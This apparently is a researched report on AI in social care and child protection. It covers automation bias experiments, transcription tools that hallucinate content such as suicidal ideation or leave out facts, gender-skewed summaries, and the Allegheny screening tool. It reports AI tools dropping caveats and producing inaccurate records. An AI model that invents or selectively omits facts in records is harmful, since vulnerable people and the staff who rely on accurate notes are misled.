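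Chanda and colleagues found a clearer benefit. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Harm was rarer still in the randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting wrong advice. That is 0.2% of all readings, or a tenth of those in which the AI was wrong. *Black Box Warning* describes an older study of real ECGs in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary treatment.

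Language models also mislead doctors who have been taught about the models' weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants looked at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

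Doctors given some faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for doctors given only sound ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. They chose the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. Three recommendations were sound in both groups, so the average probably understates the effect of a faulty one. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted loss on each faulty case was about 28 points. But the comparison group had good advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may be due to help the other doctors did not get, not to correct judgements they abandoned.

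A later trial used a similar design with 72 doctors trained in AI and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that doctors who also saw warning cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. This suggests that how an organisation presents a suggestion can change how well people review it.

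### The nearest evidence from social services

No published experiment appears to have measured how often social workers with statutory duties abandon correct judgements after receiving wrong AI advice. Wilkins and Benett (2025), in *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, compared ChatGPT with 581 child and family social workers on 12 anonymised referrals, but did not test social workers who were using it. Iriss, a Scottish charity that supports social services, calls the effect of generative AI on users' thinking and decisions "poorly understood".

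The closest experiment, reported in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), involved 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide who gets it. The researchers gave them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question, presented as a chatbot's. The researchers had written the right and wrong suggestions in advance, so that between 53% and 100% of the suggestions each caseworker saw were correct.

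The control group answered 49% of questions correctly. Caseworkers reached 76% with the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate, and 57% with the worst, which were 53% to 73% accurate. But on the easy questions, which the control group usually got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. A manager who saw only the average would conclude that a poor chatbot was helping, and would miss that its wrong suggestions were also causing staff to make mistakes on questions they would otherwise have got right.

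The experiment may overstate what would happen in an office, because the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up. Only 63% passed an attention check, although the results were in the same direction among those who did. Gosciak and colleagues kept everyone in the main analysis because they thought inattentive participants better reflected the competing demands of a caseworker's day.

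### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

Findings conflict on whether time pressure makes reviewers rely more on AI. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a 10-second countdown for half the images. Experts abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 in each condition, but their average error when they did so was larger with it, at 27.8 percentage points against 19.4. They also moved further towards the AI's figure overall under time pressure, with an average reliance of 0.54 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

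Earlier studies also disagree about time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which it made people rely more on automation and another in which it made them rely less. Time limits strengthened anchoring when people predicted students' performance but made no significant difference when consumers judged prices. The effect of time pressure may depend on whether ignoring the advice is quicker than using it. A time limit also differs from a backlog. A social worker with thirty open cases can take an hour over one, but she knows the others are waiting.

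Workload is the more relevant pressure for most reviewers. If limited attention explains automation bias, people should check less when they have several tasks at once, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same pattern for complacency. But Rosbach and colleagues note that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, so lighter caseloads would probably not remove it.

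Inexperience makes people more vulnerable to automation bias. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with category suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were also affected, with their share of correct ratings falling from 82.3% to 45.5%.

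In the pathology experiment, experts who were more confident when they judged alone relied slightly less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Average confidence also rose once the AI was available. A reviewer's statement that she feels sure after reading the suggestion is therefore poor evidence that she has checked it.

Reviewers are probably more likely to accept a suggestion that is hard to check, and adding sources does not always help. In the dermatology study, doctors who saw a wrong answer without a supporting source kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to judge its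 sources supportive. Still, a wrong answer can come with a link to a real document. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Many people suspect that fluent writing makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no studies that tested it directly. There is better evidence that language models leave out doubts when people ask them for advice. Okumura gave four recent models business scenarios in which the data showed a correlation but could not establish causation. The models pointed this out in at least 91.7% of trials when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for practical recommendations. If the same happens with care records, a social worker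 who asks a tool what to do may get fewer caveats than one who asks what the evidence shows.

Making people accountable for being right can reduce automation bias. *Check the box!*, a paper about AI in personnel selection, describes flight-simulation experiments in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. Making a reviewer responsible only for signing the form on time would probably not have this effect. In another flight simulation, two-person crews were as susceptible as people working alone, so an organisation that adds a second reviewer should not assume that the pair will be more sceptical than one person.

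### Reviewers who reject advice or follow it selectively

As well as showing automation bias, people reject advice that is better than their own judgement, which is called algorithm aversion. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* defines algorithm aversion more narrowly, as discounting guidance simply because it comes from an algorithm.

The Los Angeles caseworkers often did not follow correct advice. On the hardest questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group, but they would have scored 100% if they had always followed it. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". It does not prove that the caseworkers were averse to AI advice in particular, because nobody saw the same suggestions labelled as a colleague's. They may distrust any advice that conflicts with what they believe.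 *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* notes that research on whether people prefer or avoid advice from algorithms is inconclusive.

The same group of people can both reject correct advice and accept wrong advice. In the dermatology study, doctors who were wrong ignored the model's right answer in about 36% of cases, and doctors who were right accepted its wrong answer in about 35%. Telling them to trust the model less might have preserved some of their right answers, but also led them to reject some of its corrections.

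Field studies also suggest that officials do not always defer to machines. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of team discussions about 207 referrals, some with a risk score, in Douglas County, Colorado. They found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. By contrast, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* found that scores in a Northampton County trial led to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave employment caseworkers predictions of how long people would stay unemployed, and the caseworkers changed their behaviour "but not in the way intended".

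Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype about the person and setting it aside when it doesn't. It is harder to see than blanket trust or blanket distrust. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Automation Bias in Public Policy?*, used a survey experiment to study decision-makers' reliance on algorithmic advice, and *Michael is better than Mehmet* examines selective adherence in hiring. Suppose a social worker receives the same amber flag about two men who each manage their mother's money. She accepts the flag for the unemployed man and overrides it for the solicitor. Her 50% override rate looks like independent judgement, but only the unemployed man's family is investigated.

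An overall override rate can therefore hide bias in who benefits from the overrides. To find it, an organisation would have to compare how reviewers treat similar suggestions about different groups of people. A survey experiment can do this by changing only the name or background of an invented person, but its participants know that their answers won't affect a real family.

### How far clinical results apply to the four decisions

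The medical experiments show that trained people can give up correct judgements after wrong advice, and the Los Angeles experiment suggests that social-services staff do so too. The percentages from these experiments are not a reliable guide to everyday work, because researchers often plant errors in 30% or 50% of the suggestions, which may be far more than a working tool produces. The participants also knew they were in a study, and some may have checked more carefully than they would at work.

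There are reasons to expect automation bias to cause more trouble in care and disciplinary decisions than in clinics. A pathologist can check the tool against a correct tumour percentage, but a social worker seldom gets such feedback. In the usual experiment, people also commit to a judgement before they see the advice. Someone who starts with an AI-written assessment has no earlier judgement to defend, and there may be no way to measure how much the AI influenced her.

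Risk ratings most closely resemble the experiments because they use a scale, which makes anchoring easy to measure. A probation officer who would have chosen "low" and sees "high" might well settle on "medium", although he may give the tool more or less weight than the pathologists did. Safeguarding referrals resemble the experiments because they require a choice between two outcomes, but the American teams often discussed the facts of a case together and discounted scores that did not fit them. Their scepticism may not extend to written summaries, because a numerical score is easier to recognise as machine output than "appears confused about money" in the middle of a case note.

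The results are hardest to apply to mental-capacity assessments. The assessor meets the person and can ask more questions, which gives her evidence that a pathologist looking at a fixed image doesn't have. But an earlier note may influence which questions she asks and how she interprets the answers. If she expects confusion, she may take a long pause as a sign of it when the person is only choosing their words.

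In a disciplinary case, the accused person can supply the contrary evidence a biased reviewer would not have looked for. The night worker may produce a message showing he had told his manager he was ill. This works only if he sees the allegation and the AI material behind it before anyone decides, and the manager is still willing to change her mind.

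## Errors in AI-written notes and summaries

Decisions about Mrs Allen or the night worker usually depend on notes of what people said. When software writes those notes, an error can enter the file before anyone has an AI suggestion to review. The fullest account of how this happens in social work is *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of AI transcription tools published in February 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British body that studies how AI affects society. These tools usually draft a summary or report as well.

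The researchers carried out 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, covering 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to a digest by CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company concerned with legal rights in adult care. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were senior managers and experts from industry and universities. The researchers conclude that the tools create "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented in official records", in a passage reproduced in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*.

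### From a misheard word to a piece of evidence

Suppose Mrs Allen says of her money, "I can do it myself, but he's quicker", and the tool types "can't" instead of "can". Such mistakes are more likely with some speakers and in some settings. Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the study, said in a webinar transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that the tools can perform worse for people with some accents, people with speech impediments and people whose first language is not English. Recordings made in hospitals, or in large families where people shout over one another, also tend to produce poor output.

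The tool then condenses the transcript and drops the date from "I got in a muddle at the cash machine in the spring", so a single incident looks like a continuing problem. Combined with the misheard word, this produces "Unable to manage money. Son has bank card."

A summary can also contain things that nobody said, which engineers call hallucinations. One social worker in the study found symptoms of suicidal thoughts in a draft, although the subject had not come up in the conversation. Other interviewees found the wrong people's names. In the United States, ClearHealthCosts (2025) describes a similar complaint from a user of Alma, a therapy platform. Alma's staff replied that Upheal, its note-writing partner, had attributed the problem to hallucination because the note did not match what the therapist and client had discussed.

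Next, the tool fits the summary to a template. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, said in the same webinar that his choice of template changes what the tool keeps. The template for general meetings keeps remarks about football and the weather, while the one for formal supervision leaves them out. That is convenient in supervision, but a template that left out the weather could lose Mrs Allen's remark about the heat, which explains why she isn't eating.

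A template can also encourage the tool to draw conclusions. Under a heading such as "Memory and understanding", it may combine the muddle and the misheard "can't" into "appears confused about money". This is the least documented step. It is a plausible result of asking software to fill in a heading, but nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

The social worker reads the draft that evening, remembers the muddle, thinks the sentence is fair and signs the note. Newcastle City Council describes the usual procedure, in which staff review and edit the tool's text, then copy or download it into the case management system. Morgan said he would refuse to use a tool that could write directly to his council's system. According to Bruff, other councils are considering automating the transfer, which would remove a natural point to stop and check.

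Six months later, Mrs Allen is in hospital and another social worker reads that she "appears confused about money". The note has a colleague's name on it, so the social worker assumes the colleague observed this when meeting Mrs Allen. The social worker may be unable to check it. Dumfries and Galloway has the tool's supplier, Beam, delete transcripts within 90 days, after which the signed note may be the only account of the conversation. A court could later rely on that note.

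Claims about these errors can also become stronger as people repeat them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Christian charity CARE, refers to false warnings of suicidal ideation "reported in official records", but in the case Bruff described, the social worker removed the false statement before it reached the council's system.

### Why a reader cannot see what a summary leaves out

A manager who reads an invented remark about suicidal thoughts can ask when the person made it, but if the notes leave out a real remark, nothing in them will prompt her to ask about it.

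Suppose the tool writes "Poor appetite" whether or not Mrs Allen mentions the heat. Reading the summary, however many times, then gives the manager no evidence about whether Mrs Allen mentioned it. To find the omission, the manager needs another source, such as the full transcript or someone who was there.

A summary sometimes has signs that something may be missing, such as an empty heading or three lines about a two-hour visit, but they don't show what was left out. A long, fluent note can be just as incomplete. Bruff gave the example of a document that mentioned the weather or someone's pets when the social worker wanted it to discuss the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child. The weather was irrelevant in that case but important in Mrs Allen's, so a general rule about leaving out small talk would not solve the problem.

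The social worker who made the visit is much better placed than her manager to find errors in an AI draft, because she can compare it with what she remembers. Her memory is incomplete, though, and reading the draft first may influence it. A manager may also be checking for something other than accuracy. In Dumfries and Galloway, first-line managers make sure that records are personal to the family and do not look as though AI wrote them. This probably improves the writing, but it also removes a clue that might have made a later reader more careful.

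### Different summaries for men and women

Omissions can also follow a pattern that cannot be seen in any single note. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025), working at the London School of Economics, tested for such a pattern using a London council's records from 2010 to 2020. He started with social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, then removed very short and very long texts and any that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as notes that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence.

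Llama 3, a language model, then corrected the spelling and punctuation of each text and produced a copy with the gender swapped. For example, "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man", and the rest of the text stayed the same. Rickman discarded any pair whose sentences did not match in number and length. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

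Four models summarised both versions of every text at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were released in 2024, while Meta's BART and Google's T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. Because the two versions of each text used the same words about health and care equally often, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the model.

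Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. The table gives counts from Gemma's summaries.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical-health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental-health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

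Summaries about men contained modestly more health terms overall, with about 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms. The differences in individual words were larger. The word "text" appeared more often in summaries about women because Gemma tended to begin them with phrases such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", whereas summaries about men more often described the person directly.

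Some pairs of summaries differed in ways that could affect a decision. One man's summary said he had been in hospital with "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the summary for a woman with the same history referred to "subsequent health complications". BART included in one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" but left this out of the man's. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. That difference is not statistically significant, but Rickman notes that even one such sentence could influence a professional who reads it.

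Gemma's differences came mainly from omission. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original notes, and found only 18 inventions across the four models. The search would not have caught an invented event or feeling, so it does not contradict the suicidal-ideation case. The result suggests that a reviewer who looks only for false statements will miss most of this kind of bias. "Health complications" is true, and a social worker who reads the woman's summary never sees the man's to compare. Parker (2026), an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, similarly warns in *Scribe and prejudice?* that persistent, low-level gender bias might be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain inaccuracy.

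The study did not test whether staff would give the woman less care after reading her summary, and an assessor who meets her may correct the impression it gave. The study also used notes of at most 500 words, much shorter than a full case file. Llama 3's good result may not apply to other material, since Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias when the model summarised Wikipedia content.

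All four models are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on care notes with current ones. The closest newer evidence is *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tested five more recent models on deciding how urgently patients in an emergency department need treatment. Across 374,275 evaluations, all five models' answers varied with the patient's gender by more than chance would explain. Two models changed their answers at very different rates but were about equally likely to favour one sex over the other. A council testing its own tool would therefore need to measure both how often the output changes and in which direction. The results do not show how these models would summarise care notes, but they give little reason to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

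### How long workers spend checking

The social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute study accepted that they were responsible for correcting the tool's drafts, but they checked them in very different ways. Bruff described one approach as a two-minute read for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. Others checked the draft line by line against their memory, and some of them saved no time. CASCAIDr's digest mentions checks of an hour, and Parker writes that some workers spent "hours".

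Time alone is a poor measure of how well a worker has checked a note. A worker who spends an hour polishing sentences may find fewer errors than one who spends ten minutes replaying the passage about the bank card. But two minutes is probably too short to properly compare a note with the conversation, unless the note is very brief.

No interviewee thought AI errors were getting through in their own work, but several were worried about errors they had seen in colleagues' records. Both could be true if the interviewees were unusually careful, but it seems more likely that some people overestimate how well they check. The interviews cannot show how often errors reach the file. Councils do not have this figure either, because they mostly evaluate the tools by the hours they save.

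Workers also disagreed about how risky the tools are. CASCAIDr reports that some saw "loads and loads of risks", while others thought the main danger was forgetting to press record. Many preferred to use the tools in meetings with other professionals rather than with the people they support. Some would not record a person with paranoia or schizophrenia because it could distress them. Others had met children who were uneasy about a recording device after bad experiences of police interviews.

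Councils also have different rules on AI transcription. Some ban it in statutory assessments, capacity decisions and safeguarding, while others allow it if the person consents and the worker reviews the output. Morgan began his pilot in the adult support and protection team because its work was statutory and complex and it had many vacancies. Some police forces prohibit the tools in meetings that social workers attend, so a child protection conference may have an AI record in one area but not in another.

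There is a reasonable case both for banning AI tools from these assessments and for allowing them with human review. A ban keeps invented text out of the records where it could do the most harm, but these assessments take up much of the writing time. Allowing the tools with review saves some of that time, but makes sense only if reviewers catch the errors.

The public also appears to care whether someone checks AI notes. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment on these tools in care-needs assessments. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that the participants, all carers in England, read about an assessment with handwritten notes, with an AI summary that a social worker checked, or with an AI summary and no mention of a check. Ratings fell sharply on almost every question when the scenario did not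 mention a check. The checked AI summary did better than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the person could give enough information for a fair decision, but worse on privacy and on whether the assessment treated someone as a person. The experiment did not test how thorough the check was, so the support for AI notes may depend on a more careful review than some people's records receive.

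### Time saved against time spent checking

The best-known figures on time saved come from Swindon Borough Council in England, which tried Beam's transcription tool, Magic Notes, in adult social care in 2024. BBC News' *AI software a 'game changer' for social workers* reports that 19 social workers used it in 184 meetings between April and June. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) reports that they spent 63% less time compiling assessments and logging case notes. The government later reported a fall from 4 hours to 1.5 hours per assessment, which is almost the same percentage.

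According to Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care*, Swindon council measured the time saving itself, using baseline time studies and staff surveys. Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* calls this evaluation "independent". It may have been independent of Beam, but the council was assessing its own project, which it hoped to extend. With 19 participants, a few enthusiastic or very slow writers could also have shifted the average.

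It is unclear whether the 1.5 hours per assessment include checking the summary. If they do, the saving is 2.5 of the original 4 hours, but if checking is extra and takes an hour, the saving falls to 1.5 hours, or 38% of the original time. A two-minute check would preserve nearly all of the saving, but a reviewer is unlikely to find what the summary omitted in that time.

Social workers may have time to listen to the whole recording again. In the government figures, the average assessment conversation lasted 30 minutes after the tool was introduced. A social worker could replay all of it and still save about two hours compared with before, even if the 1.5 hours include no checking. She would save more time by replaying only the passages that matter to the decision, but she might then miss an omission elsewhere.

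Whether a social worker has time to check AI-written notes depends on her employer. Morgan said his council did not intend to cut costs, but he knew of other areas that had used the saved time to give social workers more cases. Parker argues that employers should protect the saved time for checking rather than count it as an efficiency. If a manager fills all 2.5 hours with new assessments, the social worker has more AI-written notes to check and no extra time to check them.

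Other councils also report large time savings, but these figures often rely on what staff say. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* says that practitioners in children's services reported saving about 11 hours a week in a pilot with 20 staff, and that overall weekly administrative time fell by 46%. Some of the social workers Bruff interviewed had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved "two or three minutes here or there". Such differences could come from the length of the notes, the design of the template or how carefully people check, and an average doesn't show the effect of any of these.

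### Writing as part of thinking

Some social workers object to the tools even when the notes are accurate, because writing a note makes them think. CELCIS webinar slides on AI list this concern alongside the risk that staff will lose the skills of summarising and reflecting. When Mrs Allen's social worker writes her own note, she has to work out whether a carer who "doesn't always come" has missed one visit or ten. If she can't tell, she knows what to ask next time, but she could miss the gap when reading a finished draft.

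NASW-IL, a professional body for social workers in Illinois, distinguishes a therapist's note from a transcript in *What Your AI Note Taker Isn't Telling You About Liability*. The note traditionally reflects professional judgement about what matters clinically. A tool that turns a transcript into something resembling a professional note selects what to include before the professional has done so.

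Supporters reply that taking notes gets in the way of a different kind of thinking, which happens during the conversation. In Coram's *From Insight to Impact 2025* (2025), a senior social worker at Kingston Council in London says Magic Notes lets her "maintain eye contact, listen accurately and critically reflect in the moment". Kingston wrote the piece with Beam, but social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute much the same. Some could finish work on time for the first time in years. One used the hours she saved to keep in touch with children more informally, such as by asking how school had gone. Some neurodivergent and disabled staff found that the tools made the job far more accessible.

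Human-written notes are also an imperfect standard. Morgan said his own became shorter and less informative as his career went on and he had less time. Parker accepts that a responsibly used tool may produce notes as good as, or better than, those of a stretched social worker. An overworked person typing up five visits at nine in the evening may not reflect much on them either.

Swindon's figures cast some doubt on the claim that social workers spend the time they save with the person being assessed. The council said staff spent more time in meaningful conversations, yet the average assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30. Part of the drop may be time social workers used to spend writing, which Morgan said some people put at 30% to 40% of certain complex meetings. Even at 40%, a 90-minute meeting would have included 54 minutes of conversation, well above 30. The comparison is rough,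 because the percentages come from another council and a different kind of meeting. Swindon's social workers may also have used the time for other visits. But an organisation that claims its staff now give people more attention should measure how long they spend with each person.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different stages of the work. Better listening gives social workers more to think about, but they still have to interpret what they hear. Losing this second stage may matter little for a routine record of a visit. It matters more in safeguarding, mental-capacity, disciplinary and risk-rating decisions, where they have to explain why they believed one account and not another. No study has yet shown whether social workers who write their own notes make better decisions than those who edit AI drafts.

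Some workers use the tools but still do part of the writing themselves. CASCAIDr describes people who use the tool only to record the meeting and then write the report. Others never record the meeting and dictate their own notes afterwards, sometimes in the car between visits. A social worker who dictates has to decide what matters before the software drafts anything, so she can compare the draft with her own judgement. But there is then no recording of Mrs Allen, so if the social worker forgets the remark about the hot weather, nobody can recover it from the file.

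## Safeguarding referrals and child-protection screening

Under section 47 of the Children Act 1989, councils in England must make enquiries when they have "reasonable cause to suspect" that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. Section 42 of the Care Act 2014 uses the same phrase for adults. Councils do not need proof before they start, because the purpose of the enquiries is to find out what is happening. Likewise, a home-care worker who sees fresh bruises on a client's arms can tell the council without first finding out who caused them.

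Child-protection agencies in the United States respond to about four million calls a year, according to Grimon and Mills, and do not have enough staff to visit every family. Social workers often decide within minutes whether to investigate, using one caller's account and whatever the agency already knows. Missing a child at risk and investigating a family needlessly both do harm, and a needless investigation also keeps another family waiting.

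### Why a reassuring result is dangerous

After a court convicted the nurse Lucy Letby of murdering several babies at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England, the Thirlwall Inquiry examined how the hospital had responded to deaths among babies in its care. It found that staff waited for evidence when suspicion was enough to act on. Waiting can feel responsible because a false accusation harms the colleague or parent accused.

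An AI suggestion that there is no concern makes it easier to delay a referral. Suppose a teaching assistant notices that a seven-year-old boy flinches when his stepfather collects him from school. The family has no record with social services, so a tool that scores families on their records gives the boy a risk score of 1 out of 20. The teaching assistant may take the low score as a sign that she imagined the problem.

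The score is less informative about this boy than it seems. In the Colorado tool that Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 1 meant a child had a less than 0.5% chance of entering foster care within two years. That figure is an average over all reported children with similar records, regardless of what the caller said about them. The boy's flinch may put him in a smaller and more worrying group, but the tool cannot take it into account.

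A wrongly low score is harder to catch than a wrongly high one because, without a visit, nobody collects the evidence that would show the mistake. A screener who decides against a visit because of the low score may have correctly suspected at first that the child was at risk.

### How the Allegheny Family Screening Tool works

Much of the evidence on AI in child-protection screening comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. The county has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh. The tool is a statistical model that turns public records into a score, so it is much simpler than the generative AI that drafts case notes.

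The tool affects only some reports. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the state's definition of abuse. Staff can choose whether to investigate the rest, which mainly allege neglect. Before 2016, they could look up a family's history in the county's databases, but had little guidance on how to use it.

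*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version of the tool, which the county used until November 2018.

| Part of the tool | How it worked in the first version |
|---|---|
| Input data | Demographic details of the children, carers and alleged perpetrators, with their child-protection, criminal and public behavioural-health records and their use of public assistance |
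| Outcomes predicted | Removal to foster care within two years if the county investigated, and another report within two years if it did not |
| Score | 1 to 20 for each child and each outcome, of which staff saw only the highest |
| Default | Investigate if any child's removal score was 18 or more |
| Supervisor | Made the final decision on every report, and had to document the reasons for overriding the default |

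A family with a removal score of 17 and a re-report score of 15 would appear on the screen as 17. If the scores were reversed, the screen would still show 17, even though the higher score was now for another phone call rather than a removal. Staff could not tell from the number alone which outcome, or which child, had produced it.

The order of the steps matters because a reviewer who has already formed a view can compare it with the score. In Cheng and colleagues' account, the call screener gathered information and made a recommendation before running the tool, then passed everything to a supervisor. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), based on observations at the same office, describes screeners using the score to make their recommendation. Practice may have varied between workers. In both accounts, the supervisor received the recommendation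 and the score together.

A supervisor could follow the default and investigate a family with a score of 20 without explaining why, but had to give reasons for not investigating. Cheng and colleagues calculated that supervisors overrode the default for 21% of the children it covered.

The county has since released a second version of the tool, which dropped the data on public assistance and added birth records. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the tool predicts the risk of removal if the county investigates, and that the county investigates the highest-scoring families by default unless a supervisor overrides this. Their July 2026 article describes the tool in the present tense, so it appears to be still in use.

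Two Colorado counties have used tools from the same developers. Cheng and colleagues report that Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped commercial tools after brief trials because error rates were high and staff could not see how the tools worked. Los Angeles later began introducing a tool from the Allegheny team. Grimon and Mills cite a 2022 news report that Oregon had stopped using its own tool.

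### Why predicted removal is not the same as present danger

A screener wants to know whether a child is safe now, but the tool predicts foster care over two years as a proxy for long-term maltreatment. *AI Mismatches* (2025) identifies this mismatch as a source of possible harm. For example, if a father started drinking again this week, the screener could not use a two-year forecast to decide whether someone should visit tonight.

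Removal also requires someone to report the child, an investigator to find a serious problem, and a court to order the removal. Two children may face the same danger at home, but only one has a grandmother who can take him in before a court gets involved. A model trained on past removals therefore learns partly about danger and partly about how agencies and courts have responded to it.

Cheng and colleagues' list of inputs contains records about the family but not what the caller has just reported. The Colorado tool also left out the current allegation, so a child could score low despite a serious new report. Conversely, a child whose family has a long history may score high when the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. Colorado trained its teams not to investigate such a child on the score alone.

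People can read a high score as more certain than it is. On Colorado's 1 to 20 scale, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance that a child would be removed to foster care within two years, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The screen also showed these percentages, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score.

The same mismatch makes it hard to say whether the tool or the workers were more accurate. Cheng and colleagues first found that the Allegheny tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, against 46.5% for workers who used it. After the county supplied a corrected dataset, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* that the workers were slightly ahead, at 50.4% against 48.4%. They concluded that the data could not show which was more accurate. Both analyses also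 measured the workers' accuracy by removals and new reports, which the workers were not trying to predict.

### A fault that showed workers the wrong scores

For part of the tool's first years, a technical fault gave staff wrong scores for some families. Some database queries returned zero when the true value was higher, so a parent with several past reports could appear to have none. Deliberately giving staff wrong scores for real children would have been unethical, but the fault let researchers see whether staff noticed when the tool was wrong.

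De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 reports in which staff saw a score and were free to decide. They recalculated each score with the correct data and compared it with the displayed score. If staff had simply followed the screen, they would have treated two families with the same displayed score alike.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of the time if it should have been higher, and about 30% of the time if it was correct or too high. Among families that should have had the default to investigate, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

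The investigations suggest that the workers were right to be suspicious. Investigators offered services to more than half of the underestimated families in the 11 to 15 range, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that range. The investigators could also have been wrong, but they had visited the homes.

After the tool was introduced, workers investigated 71% of the highest-risk reports, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. They were using the score to choose different families to investigate, but still departed from it when other information contradicted it.

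The results for wrongly high scores were less reassuring. Staff investigated 66% of reports when the screen showed a default to investigate. They overrode the default more often when it appeared only because of the fault, but still investigated 57% of those reports.

The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, looked more closely at these cases in a longer paper with a similar title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. After adjusting for the month, the type of allegation and the worker who took the call, they estimated that a wrong default was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of an investigation. They called this a slight tendency towards automation bias, specifically errors of commission. The estimate rests on only 41 cases, and the result (p = 0.02) did not meet the paper's 0.01 threshold for statistical significance.

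If the tendency is real, the approval rule is one plausible cause, because screeners had to persuade a supervisor to depart from the default but not to accept it. Workers may also have thought a needless visit less serious than missing a child at risk. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so the 41 cases cannot distinguish between them.

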